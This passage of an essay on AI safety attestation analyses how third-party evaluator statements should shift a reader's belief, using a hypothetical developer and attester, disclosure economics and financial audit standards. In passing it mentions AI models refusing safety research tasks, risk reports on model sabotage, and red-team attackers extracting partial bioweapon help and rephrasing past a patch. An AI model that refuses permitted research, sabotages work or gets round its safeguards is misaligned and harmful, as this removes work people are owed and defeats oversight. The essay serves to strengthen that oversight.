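Calder might quietly engage three attesters and publish one favourable statement. Suppose each has the better of Tarn's two records (*d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05) and their mistakes are independent. If the claim is true, at least one of the three is almost certain to be favourable, since the chance that all three object is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. If the claim is false, the chance that all three object is 0.8³ = 0.512, so Calder has a 0.488 chance of getting a favourable statement. The likelihood ratio is about 1 ÷ 0.488, or 2.05, and the manager's belief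 should rise only to about 0.83. With ten attesters, the ratio would be 1.12 and belief would rise only slightly, to 0.72.

The attester that Calder quotes may have read the report carefully, reached an honest conclusion and never heard of the other two attesters. The manager still needs to know about them, because a full account would often change the verdict. One favourable statement and two objections would lower the manager's belief to about 0.04, while three favourable statements would raise it above 0.99.

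Milgrom analyses a similar problem, in which a salesman has a fixed number of facts about a product but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. This defence works only if the buyer knows how many facts there are. Milgrom suggests considering the case where the buyer cannot verify that number, but does not pursue it. Calder's readers face that case, because they cannot verify how many attesters Calder was prepared to try. If the manager thinks it equally likely that Calder was prepared to try one or three, the ratio is about 2.8 and the manager's belief should reach 0.87.

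Calder could recover the full 4.75 by naming its attester before the work starts and credibly confirming that there are no others. This would take almost no effort and reveal nothing to an attacker. But if Tarn then published nothing, readers might infer that its findings were unfavorable to Calder.

### What silence is worth

A publication veto is a developer's contractual right to stop an attester from publishing, as OpenAI could legally have done with some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Calder announces Tarn's engagement, then vetoes every unfavourable finding. Suppose also that, whether the claim is true or false, 20 per cent of engagements end with nothing published for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled product or an illness on Tarn's staff.

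If the claim is true, the chance of silence is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24. If it is false, the chance is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.84. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.29, and the manager's belief should fall from 0.70 to 0.40. The manager should now think the claim is more likely false than true, even though nobody has published anything against Calder.

The result depends heavily on how often engagements end silently for unrelated reasons. If 60 per cent did, belief would fall only to 0.61. If none did, silence would lower belief to 0.13, as much as an open objection would.

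If nobody outside knew of the engagement, readers would learn nothing from silence, because they would see the same thing whether Tarn had objected, fallen ill or never been hired. A reader who thinks there is a one in ten chance of a secret engagement on the same terms should lower their belief, but only from 0.70 to 0.69. That change is negligible in practice, so a developer with a veto has a strong reason to announce its attester only after a good result.

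The veto does not reduce the value of a published favourable statement. With the innocent silences included, Tarn publishes one with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 if the claim is true and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 if it is false. The ratio is still 4.75, so a reader would be wrong to dismiss every statement made under a veto.

A favourable attestation is weaker evidence if the veto changes what Tarn writes. An attester that expects Calder to block an objection may soften it to get it published. If Tarn turned half its objections into favourable statements, *d* would fall to 0.4 and *f* to 0.025. The ratio would then be about 1.6, and belief would rise only to 0.79. Readers would find this hard to detect because the softened statements would look like the sincere ones.

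Even without softening, a veto misleads readers who consider only the statements that are published. Of many engagements like Calder's, 58 per cent would produce a favourable statement and 42 per cent would end in silence. A reader who moved to 0.92 after each favourable statement and stayed at 0.70 after each silence would have an average belief of about 0.83 in claims of which only 70 per cent were true. Readers who raise their belief after a favourable statement therefore have to lower it after silence.

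### Two attesters who rely on one answer

Calder could hire a second evaluator and publish both verdicts. If both are favourable and the evaluators' errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 4.75 × 4.75, or about 22.6, and the manager's belief rises to 0.98.

But both evaluators may have relied on Calder's statement that it tested only the twelve attackers in the report. Suppose that, in 15 per cent of the cases where the safeguards would fail, this statement is false and hides the failure from everyone who relies on it. Each evaluator still catches 80 per cent of false claims overall, and their other mistakes are independent. Both would now pass a false claim about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if all their mistakes were independent. The combined ratio is only about 5.9, which raises the manager's belief to 0.93, barely above the 0.92 from Tarn alone. Adding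 more evaluators who rely on the same statement cannot raise it above 0.94.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) uses the same likelihood ratios to prove the extreme version of this. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, even though each follower is as reliable as he is. If a second person is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second opinion adds no evidence, even if that person agrees only 40 per cent of the time.

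Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The Calder example does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that one false answer can mislead two people who accept it.

Goldman says a second opinion can add something in two ways. The second expert may reach the same conclusion independently, as an evaluator would by hiring its own attackers. Or the second expert may start from the first one's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and find that they fail. The second way takes fewer resources, and it can work even if Calder supplies all the evidence. In 2025, METR found a doubtful answer this way by asking follow-up questions about Anthropic's assurance checklist. Another evaluator that merely accepted the same answer would have added no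 information.

### Why companies should disclose everything, and why they don't

Economists have a much harsher view of withheld evidence than the one in the silence example. They argue that, under some conditions, buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, so the seller should disclose everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a monopolist who sells apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and cannot lie about the number, but may be vague. Buyers conclude that a box labeled "at least six apples" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers will pay only for the lowest number consistent with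 the label, the seller does best to print the true number.

The process by which secrecy collapses is called unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, which is 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grades. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, which prompts another group to reveal theirs, and so on until only the weakest student has nothing to gain.

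The argument depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom's version requires that the seller cannot misreport, that communication is free and that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Grossman's requires that buyers can check a claim after the sale at no cost and that they reason correctly about the seller's motives. He shows that when quality is too hard to describe or verify, a warranty against a visible event, such as a breakdown, can serve the same purpose. A warranty would help a hospital whose assistant keeps crashing, but it would do little for the victims of a weapon.

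Calder's red-team report violates several of these assumptions. Readers could not verify it themselves, and publishing it might be dangerous. Certifiers can help with verification. Asseyer and Weksler point out that in many markets, sellers get the verifiable information they disclose from an intermediary that has judged their goods against a standard. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model of costly disclosure addresses the separate problem of the danger of publication.

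Verrecchia assumes that investors know the manager has the information and that revealing it has a fixed cost. In Smith's simplified version, the manager speaks only if the news is good enough to cover that cost. Suppose a student who reveals a grade loses the equivalent of 0.3 grade points. Students below 2.6 stay silent. Employers credit them with the silent group's average of 2.3, which is what a student with 2.6 would have left after revealing it. If the loss rises to a full point, nobody reveals anything, and employers can't tell the best student from the worst.

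A report on attempts to get help with biological weapons is probably near that end of the scale. Even a developer with excellent results would have good reason not to publish it, so readers should not hold its absence much against any developer. A one-page attestation is much easier to publish. Once any developer with good results could get one fairly easily, unravelling could start again, and readers should begin to wonder about developers that have none.

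Smith notes that the fixed cost is often criticized because in practice the cost may depend on how well the firm is doing. For safety evidence, it very likely depends on the result. An attacker would learn fairly little from the eleven failed attacks on Calder but a lot from the wording that worked. A developer with bad results therefore often has a stronger security reason for secrecy than one with good results, so even an honest redaction on security grounds may be slight evidence of bad results.

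Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers would withhold information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information. Managers with nothing to report cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Suppose one student in five has no grade yet. Students with grades below about 2.62 will then stay silent, because employers will take some of them for ungraded students of average ability. The silence in Tarn's engagement works in much the same way, because readers may mistake a vetoed silence for an innocent one.

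According to Smith, disclosure costs are the likelier explanation for withholding when managers plainly have the information, as when firms redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Dye's model fits better when outsiders cannot tell whether a result exists, as with some drug trials. Disclosure costs are therefore the likelier explanation for a developer that has published a redacted safety report. Dye's model fits a developer that may or may not have engaged an attester, but announcing the engagement would remove that uncertainty.

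Real managers disclose bad news more often than either model predicts. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that such models could not explain how often managers issue poor forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. Anthropic invited METR to comment publicly on its risk reports, and METR raised many objections. It would therefore be too harsh to assume the worst from every silence, but silence should usually lower a reader's confidence.

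### How little a monopoly certifier may reveal

So far Tarn has been trying to inform people. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, considers a certifier that chooses what to reveal in its own interest. In a class of markets with only one certifier, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

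Unravelling explains how a certificate that reveals almost nothing can be so valuable. Suppose the values of sellers' goods are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers assume that an uncertified good is worthless. The certifier charges just under 50 and certifies everyone. Buyers still cannot tell a good worth 5 from one worth 95, so they pay the average value of 50 for each and do not overpay on average. Sellers would get nothing without a certificate, so they all pay the fee, and the certifier gets almost all the money buyers spend.

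This result requires that sellers cannot change the quality of what they sell. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers can lower quality, a certifier has to reveal information to give them an incentive not to. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) studies sellers who choose their quality. It finds that a certifier improves buyers' information and sellers' incentives, though quality remains lower than if buyers could see everything. Albano and Lizzeri's model is closer to the situation of AI developers, who decide how much to spend on safeguards. Lizzeri's result also assumes a certifier that pursues its own profit, which does not describe a nonprofit such as METR well.

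The pattern is still worth looking out for, particularly in a bare statement that a model "meets the threshold". Such statements are common in product testing. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, which issues pass-or-fail labels and typically keeps exact test results confidential. A pass alone may be enough if the standard is public and demanding. If Tarn's threshold were undemanding or secret, its certificate would be close to the one Lizzeri's monopolist sells.

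Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. But in AI safety, having more attesters would also let a developer that can hide its engagements try more of those attesters.

### How an outsider can judge an attester

The result of the calculation is only as accurate as the reader's estimate of *d*, and a hospital manager can hardly observe Tarn's work directly. In his paper on this problem, Goldman asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject can reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

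A novice who cannot follow the arguments between two experts can still learn something from the exchange. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never does, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. Attestation usually removes this sign, because a rival who has not seen the evidence has little to rebut. METR's reviews preserve some of it, because readers can compare Anthropic's report with METR's objections and see which objections Anthropic met by revising its text. Readers would learn more if two evaluators with the same access disagreed in public.

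Agreement among other experts helps to the extent that they are independent. Goldman thinks credentials ultimately depend on agreement too, since the people who award them certify that a candidate shares their methods and basic beliefs. He also warns that a whole field may share a bias. Researchers who compete for money and recognition may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence, and a novice would find this very hard to notice.

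Information about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The sponsors' choices of which drugs to study could explain some of that gap. But if any of it came from reluctance to criticise, favourable conclusions in the company-sponsored studies had a lower *d* and deserved less weight. For the same reason, a reader of Tarn's page should want to know who paid for it.

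Goldman considers track records possibly the best evidence of expertise. In his example, few people today could work out whether an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. A novice can recognise experts by checking enough predictions of this kind, even without the knowledge needed to make them.

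Claims about safeguards against misuse can sometimes pass this test. If Tarn says that Calder's safeguards withstand expert attackers and someone publishes a simple way around them a week later, everybody learns something about Tarn's reliability. Claims that a catastrophe is very unlikely are much harder to score, because most people would expect a year without one whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million.

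In its reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage and automated research, METR criticised the evidence repeatedly, sometimes severely, but agreed each time with the headline conclusion that the risk was very low. An excellent evaluator would produce this record if all the conclusions were true, but so would an evaluator that would never reject a headline conclusion. The criticisms are good evidence that METR reads carefully and is willing to embarrass a developer. They are weaker evidence about how often it would object if the main claim were false, which is what the manager needs to know.

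### Conclusions without reasons

Publishing the evidence would give people reasons they can test, which a bare attestation cannot do. Goldman discusses the philosopher John Hardwig's argument that a layperson's reliance on an expert is blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have good grounds for thinking that the expert has them, such as the expert's strong track record. An attestation at its best gives readers grounds of this kind. They may be enough to justify belief, but they don't let anyone find out whether the attester misread the evidence.

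Readers lose less when the attester publishes some of the evidence. METR published the flawed answer options from Anthropic's staff survey, so anyone can see what was wrong with it. On that point, readers need only trust that METR copied the options correctly. But METR published only its conclusion that Anthropic had settled the doubt about why Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety research tasks, so nobody outside the two organisations could spot an error in Anthropic's explanation.

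Defenders of attestation can reply that most readers could not assess the raw evidence anyway. Grossman remarks that a doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might have to give the patient four years of medical school. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle a dispute between experts by assessing the issue themselves. A hospital manager who spent a weekend reading Calder's sixty pages would probably be no better informed afterwards. Partial answers that a biologist would recognise as harmless might even alarm the manager, or irrelevant refusals might reassure them.

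This argument works well against asking the public to judge the evidence unaided, but much less well against publication, because other experts would test the published evidence. Suppose publication brought in outside specialists who caught half of the failures that Tarn missed. The chance that someone would object to a false claim would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. If false alarms stayed as rare as before, the likelihood ratio of a clean result would double to 9.5, and the manager's belief would rise to 0.96 even if the manager read none of the evidence. Calder also could not choose or veto these specialists.

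The manager would still have to know that specialists had read the report. If none had, the absence of complaints would be no more informative than the silence of an attester nobody had hired.

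## How do financial audit opinions vouch for records that investors never see?

Shareholders have the same problem as the hospital manager. A listed company publishes its accounts but withholds the invoices, contracts, bank letters and spreadsheets behind them. An auditor examines some of this material and publishes an opinion, usually with a single sentence at its core. Accountants have spent decades agreeing on the wording of that sentence, how much work an auditor must do before giving it, and what an auditor must do when a company refuses to show something. AI evaluators could copy many of these rules, though a few depend on features of accounts that safety claims don't have.

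### From the company's claims to one sentence

When a company lists £40 million of inventory in its accounts, its managers are claiming that the goods exist, that the company owns them, that the list is complete and that £40 million is a proper value. Auditors call these claims assertions and test them in different ways. An auditor might observe the company's stock count, read the purchase contracts, and compare the recorded value with recent sale prices. The auditor can also check money owed to the company by asking customers in writing whether they agree with the figure.

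An auditor does not test everything, but judges where a serious error or fraud is most likely and concentrates on those areas. This involves learning how the company's internal controls work, but the auditor does not normally vouch for those controls and states this in the standard report. Similarly, an AI evaluator may have heard a lot about a developer's monitoring system without vouching for it.

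Auditors record their tests and results in confidential working papers, which inspectors may see but investors never do. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets international standards for this work, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. The IAASB's *Reporting on Audited Financial Statements* (2015) requires the papers to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand its significant judgments.

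The company's board learns more than investors do. The auditor must tell the board about significant findings and difficulties, and must explain if management has chosen an accounting method that the rules allow but the auditor thinks is not the most appropriate. Investors then get the public report, in which the auditor first gives its opinion, then names the standards it followed, declares its independence from the company and confirms that it had sufficient evidence.

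A clean audit opinion most resembles the truth statement among the five statements that Tarn might sign about Calder, because the auditor compares the accounts with what actually happened at the company. But the auditor vouches only for the description, so a company can publish fair accounts of a disastrous year and get a clean opinion. In the same way, Calder could announce that nine of its twelve experts had broken its safeguards, and Tarn could honestly give that announcement a clean opinion. A hospital that checked only whether the opinion was clean might then buy a dangerous product.

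### Four opinions

An auditor who finds nothing seriously wrong gives an unmodified opinion. The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* sets out three alternatives: a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer of opinion. The choice depends on whether the auditor found a misstatement or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand them.

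The table gives a shortened example of each opinion. Tarn's version assumes that Calder has published a statement of its red-team results and that an outside body has published criteria for such statements. The adverse opinion and the disclaimer assume worse facts than the original example.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Sample wording for accounts | Tarn's wording for Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
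| Unmodified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material misstatement | "In our opinion, the accounts present fairly, in all material respects, the company's financial position." | "In our opinion, Calder's statement presents its test results fairly, in all material respects." |
| Qualified | A misstatement or a gap in the evidence is material but not pervasive | "In our opinion, except for the overvalued inventory, the accounts present the company's position fairly." | "In our opinion, except for the omission of six partial answers, Calder's statement presents its test results fairly." |
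| Adverse | Misstatements are material and pervasive | "In our opinion, because they leave out a subsidiary, the accounts do not present the group's position fairly." | "In our opinion, because nine experts obtained useful answers, Calder's statement does not present its test results fairly." |
| Disclaimer | Evidence is missing, and the possible effects are material and pervasive | "We do not express an opinion on the accounts." | "Calder showed us the results of only two experts, so we do not express an opinion on its statement." |

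The same gap in the evidence can lead to different opinions. In two of the model reports attached to ISA 705, the auditor cannot access the people and records of a business in which the company has invested. In one, the investment is material but limited in its effect on the accounts, so the auditor qualifies the opinion. In the other, the investment makes up more than 90 per cent of the group's net assets, so the auditor disclaims an opinion.

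This distinction is harder to apply to safety. A £5 million error in a company's inventory doesn't change its bank balance, so a reader can discount one figure and still use the others. But an attacker needs only one method that works. Calder patched the wording that the twelfth expert found, but nobody tested the patch. If it blocks only that exact wording, an attacker could rephrase the request, and Calder's claim that its safeguards withstand expert attackers would be false. The missing test therefore affects the whole claim. Tarn could give an opinion on Calder's statement of past results, but should probably disclaim one on the broader claim until Calder repeats the test. A claim limited to past events is easier to attest to, but a hospital mainly wants to know what will happen after it buys the assistant.

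Tarn could not soften the disclaimer by adding a clean opinion on a smaller part of Calder's claim. An auditor who disclaims or gives an adverse opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on a single item in the same report, because it would contradict the overall verdict. The IAASB also rejects phrases such as "subject to" in a qualified opinion because they are not clear or forceful enough. These rules would help keep attesters from softening their objections, since a reader who sees the heading "Qualified Opinion" knows something is wrong before reading the details.

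METR's reviews don't use these categories, and some of its verdicts would be hard to fit into them. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not with the evidence for it. An auditor can reach a similar position, because being unable to carry out one test doesn't count as a gap in the evidence if the auditor can get enough evidence another way. But the auditor would then give one labelled opinion on the published document, which is less informative than METR's separate verdicts on the claim and the argument. The advantage of the audit categories is that a reader can tell in a few seconds whether two auditors reached the same kind of conclusion about two different companies, which isn't yet possible with two AI evaluators.

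The categories are also stable. The PCAOB's rules for American auditors use the same four, and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept the three modified opinions when it revised its edition of the standard, *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

### When the company refuses access

Suppose Calder hires Tarn and then refuses to hand over the transcripts of the twelfth expert's attack. A financial auditor in this position must ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects are material but confined, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. An auditor who qualifies or disclaims must publish why the evidence is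 missing. One who withdraws may have a legal or professional duty to tell regulators or the company's owners why.

Refusing an auditor access therefore seldom helps a company much. The law requires most large companies to publish audited accounts, so investors notice when an opinion is missing, and there are few innocent explanations. A missing opinion counts against the company almost as much as an open objection from the auditor. An AI developer that hires an evaluator voluntarily, however, can usually let the arrangement end without anybody noticing.

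If a company leaves out something that the accounting rules require it to disclose, the auditor must describe the omission. The auditor must also include the missing information in the audit report if this is practicable and legal and there is enough evidence for it. No AI evaluator seems to have such a duty. Under a similar rule, Tarn itself would have to disclose, despite Calder's commercial objections, that one expert got partial answers to six requests. AI attestation would need a further exception for information that is dangerous in itself, such as the wording of the attack, but that exception would not cover the count of six.

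### Reasonable and limited assurance

An audit gives reasonable assurance, which the IAASB defines as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. Auditors must state this limit in their reports, where they also explain that fraud is harder to detect than error because it may involve forgery, collusion or deliberate omissions.

For work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, practitioners use the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), which allows either reasonable or limited assurance. According to AuditXYZ's guide to the standard, a practitioner states a reasonable assurance conclusion positively, for example that a report conforms to the criteria, and a limited assurance conclusion negatively, with a phrase such as "nothing has come to our attention". For limited assurance, which takes less work, the practitioner typically asks more questions of management, looks for figures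 that seem out of line, and does fewer detailed tests.

If Tarn gave Calder reasonable assurance, its conclusion might read, "In our opinion, Calder's statement presents its red-team results fairly." Before signing, Tarn might trace every reported result to a transcript, have its own biologists rescore the answers, and interview several of the experts. If it gave limited assurance, Tarn would write, "Nothing came to our attention that makes us believe Calder's statement is materially wrong." Before signing that, it might read the report, question the staff who ran the test, and rescore a small sample.

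The lighter work is less likely to catch a false claim, so the negative sentence should raise the hospital manager's belief by less than the positive one. Accounting standards don't quantify the difference. The negative sentence would also be true if Tarn had barely looked. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the report to summarize the work, and readers of a limited-assurance report need that summary more than they need the conclusion.

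AI attestation could start with limited assurance and become more demanding later. Protiviti (2025), a consulting firm, describes regulators doing this with companies' sustainability reports, in some cases moving from limited to reasonable assurance over several years. Attesters also began this work before it had a dedicated standard. In 2021, 99 per cent of the world's largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or its national equivalents for it, according to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*. The dedicated standard, ISSA 5000, came out in November 2024 and applies to reporting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

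The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose mainly measure how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and look at risks across the whole company. They think the two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer. No financial auditor promises that much, since even reasonable assurance comes with a warning about forgery and collusion. The top level may be a useful target for research, but if the public waited for it, they would be holding AI evaluators to a higher standard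 than they have ever applied to accountants.

### What readers must be able to get hold of

An auditor can keep the evidence confidential, but the standard for judging it has to be public. According to Ciferi's guide to ISAE 3000, one condition for accepting an engagement is that the criteria are suitable and available to the intended users. Readers who can't see the criteria learn almost nothing from being told that a report "meets the criteria". If Calder's internal policy counts fewer than ten partial answers as a success but is kept secret, Tarn should decline to use it as the criteria for a public statement.

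The rules on summaries are stricter. The IAASB's *ISA 810 (Revised), Engagements to Report on Summary Financial Statements* (2016) allows an auditor to vouch for a shortened version of a company's accounts, and one of the two permitted wordings is that it is a "fair summary" of the audited accounts. Only the auditor of the full accounts may sign this, because anyone else would lack the necessary knowledge. Management must also agree to make the full accounts available to the summary's readers "without undue difficulty", and the auditor must warn those readers that the summary is no substitute for the full version. If the full accounts received an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor may not give any opinion on the summary.

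Tarn's fair-summary statement about Calder would break two of these rules, because Tarn has read the red-team report but not audited it, and the hospital manager can't get the full report. Accountants would consider a summary of such a report a poor basis for an opinion, with good reason. Anyone who doubts a summary of a company's accounts can check it against the full accounts, which makes a misleading summary risky to publish, but nobody outside Calder and Tarn could catch a misleading summary of the red-team report.

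An exception in ISA 810 may suit AI better. It lets the full accounts stay unavailable if a law or regulation says so and sets out how to prepare the summary. A legislature could do the same for safety evidence by allowing developers to withhold dangerous test reports and listing what the public summary must contain. For Calder, the list might include the number of attackers, the hours they spent, the number of full and partial answers, and whether anyone retested the fixes. Tarn could then check the summary against that list.

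The standard also applies when a company plans to mention that its auditor has reported on a summary but to leave out the report itself. The auditor must then ask the company to include the report. If the company refuses, the auditor must take further steps, which may include telling readers directly that the reference is inappropriate. An AI evaluator should want the same right before a developer names it in a launch announcement.

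### Two versions of a security report

Companies that store other people's data face a problem closer to Calder's, because a detailed account of their security could help an attacker. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has two reports for this. A SOC 2 report describes the system and gives an accountant's opinion on the company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The fuller kind, Type 2, covers several months and also lists each control, how the accountant tested it and what the test found. Only readers who know enough about the system to understand the report, such as customers and their auditors, may have it, and they usually sign a confidentiality agreement.

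Anyone may read a SOC 3 report. The accountant applies the same published criteria as for a SOC 2 report and gives an opinion, but the SOC 3 report leaves out the list of tests and results. An accountant may find that a few controls failed on some occasions and still conclude that the company met the criteria overall. A customer with the SOC 2 report can see those failures and decide whether they affect its own data, while a reader of the SOC 3 report sees only the favourable conclusion.

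Calder could publish a short report in the style of SOC 3 and give hospitals a longer one under a confidentiality agreement. The hospitals' security staff would then also examine the evidence critically, for their own reasons. They could learn that one expert had partly succeeded in hour thirty-three without learning how. But a confidentiality agreement with hundreds of customers is too weak to protect the wording of an attack that yields help with biological weapons, so the most sensitive pages would still go only to Tarn. A SOC 2 report also reaches those whose data is at stake, whereas most of the people a biological weapon might harm have no contract with Calder and would not receive the restricted report.

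### Management's signature

Near the end of an audit, the company's managers sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. Under the international standard ISA 580, such confirmations, called written representations, are necessary evidence but are never sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. For example, an auditor still has to go to the warehouse to check the inventory even if managers have confirmed in writing that it exists. If managers refuse to sign the basic confirmations, or the auditor seriously doubts their integrity, the auditor disclaims an opinion on the accounts.

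METR's assurance checklist closely resembles this letter. METR did some checking of Anthropic's answers, but a financial auditor would want much more evidence for any answer that the conclusion depends on. For example, to check whether a developer penalised its model during training for writing about deception, an auditor might inspect the training code and logs, or pick training runs at random and ask the engineers responsible. If the developer's word were the only evidence for an important fact, the auditor would have to qualify or disclaim the opinion. If AI evaluators followed ISA 580 strictly, many of their present conclusions would probably include the words "except for the possible effects of".

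Financial auditors have an advantage over reviewers of AI safety evidence because a company's customers and banks keep their own records of its transactions. Managers who want to hide a false bank balance have to deceive or corrupt someone outside the company. Few outsiders have independent records of how a developer trained its model. Computing power may be a partial exception, since a cloud provider knows roughly how much it supplied. A letter from the provider would have helped METR check the physical compute in Anthropic's estimate of effective compute, but not the part due to better algorithms.

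### Omissions that readers can see, and one that they cannot

Accounting rules sometimes let a company leave out information that would hurt it. Suppose a rival is suing a company for £500 million, and the company privately expects to pay £200 million. If it published the £200 million figure, the rival would know what to hold out for. Paragraph 92 of the IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* lets the company leave out details that would seriously prejudice its position in such a dispute. (The IASB sets international accounting rules, and the IAASB sets international auditing rules.) The exception is for extremely rare cases, and the company must still disclose the general nature of the dispute, that it has withheld information, and why.

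The company also has to keep the £200 million in its books. The exception covers only the details in the notes, so the company must still recognise a probable payment as a liability. Investors therefore see total liabilities that include the withheld item, and the auditor checks that the amount is reasonable. AI developers could do the same. Calder might keep its successful attack secret but include its effect in a published estimate of risk, and Tarn could confirm that it had done so. Readers would then see how much the attack affected the estimate without learning its details.

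Companies don't always keep to the narrow terms of the exception. The steel company voestalpine invokes paragraph 92 with a sentence about withholding details that could seriously harm "the company's interests". Taken alone, that sentence would not meet the paragraph's conditions, because it names no dispute and a company's interests are broader than its position in a lawsuit. AI safety reports are likely to contain similar boilerplate, which is why METR's corrections to Anthropic's redaction labels were worth making.

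The auditor can also withhold information. Auditors of listed companies must describe the key audit matters, which are the most significant issues in the audit, and explain how they dealt with each one. A typical example is the value of an asset that nobody has recently bought or sold. The requirement originally applied to listed companies and to some others by law. PIOB (2025), the body that oversees the IAASB, records that the IAASB has since amended its standards to follow new definitions of listed and public interest entities. The requirement may therefore now cover a slightly different set of companies.

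An auditor may leave out a key audit matter if the law forbids its disclosure. Otherwise the auditor may omit it only in extremely rare circumstances, when the harm from publication would outweigh the public benefit, and never if the company has already disclosed the matter. Management may explain why it fears publication, in writing if the auditor asks, but the auditor must make the decision. The auditor must also tell the board and record the reasons in the working papers, and can encourage the company to publish the less sensitive part. This is a better way to decide on a redaction than letting the AI developer decide and the evaluator comment afterwards.

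The public result is much worse. If the withheld matter was the only one, the auditor may report that there are "no key audit matters to communicate", which is also the wording for an audit in which none arose, so investors can't tell the two cases apart. Similarly, in Dye's model, a manager with bad news can hide among managers with no news. The defence is presumably that admitting to a secret would sometimes reveal it, since investors who learned that an auditor was hiding something about a bank might start to withdraw their money. This could occasionally apply to AI, for example when a hint about an unfixed vulnerability would send attackers looking for it. In most cases, though, METR's practice of marking each redaction is better than the auditor's, and closer to the rule in IAS 37.

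### Did the longer reports tell investors anything?

Regulators introduced key audit matters because investors complained that every clean opinion looked the same. In the United States, the PCAOB has a similar requirement for critical audit matters. The evidence that investors learned much from these disclosures is weak. Britain began requiring longer audit reports in 2013, but *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) found no significant change in how investors reacted to companies' annual reports. *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2023) reached a similar result and concluded that companies had already disclosed most of the risks the auditors described.

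The extra paragraphs may still have been useful despite these findings. A company that expects its auditor to discuss an uncertain estimate may explain the estimate better in its own accounts, and the IAASB anticipated that some would. Investors would then learn more from the company rather than from the auditor. Under the rules, an auditor should also normally avoid giving information the company hasn't made public, and should press management to publish it instead.

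The same kind of commentary would probably be more informative for AI. Readers of an audit report already have the full accounts, past results and the work of analysts, while readers of an AI attestation often have little more than a summary, so a detail such as the wording of Anthropic's staff survey can be new to them. Tarn could usefully write a few such paragraphs about Calder, starting with the untested patch. It would need to avoid the standardised language that makes such paragraphs less useful over time, a danger the IAASB also mentions.

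### How well the comparison with accounting holds

Investors' trust in auditors depends on much more than the wording of audit opinions. The table compares the main supports for that trust with the situation in AI in late 2026.

| Support | Financial audit | AI attestation now | Could AI attestation acquire it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers have the document that the attester vouches for | Yes, the full accounts | Partly, as redacted reports or summaries | Mostly, apart from dangerous details |
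| Readers have the criteria | Yes | Seldom in enough detail | Yes |
| Conclusions use fixed categories | Yes | No, each evaluator has its own | Yes, almost at once |
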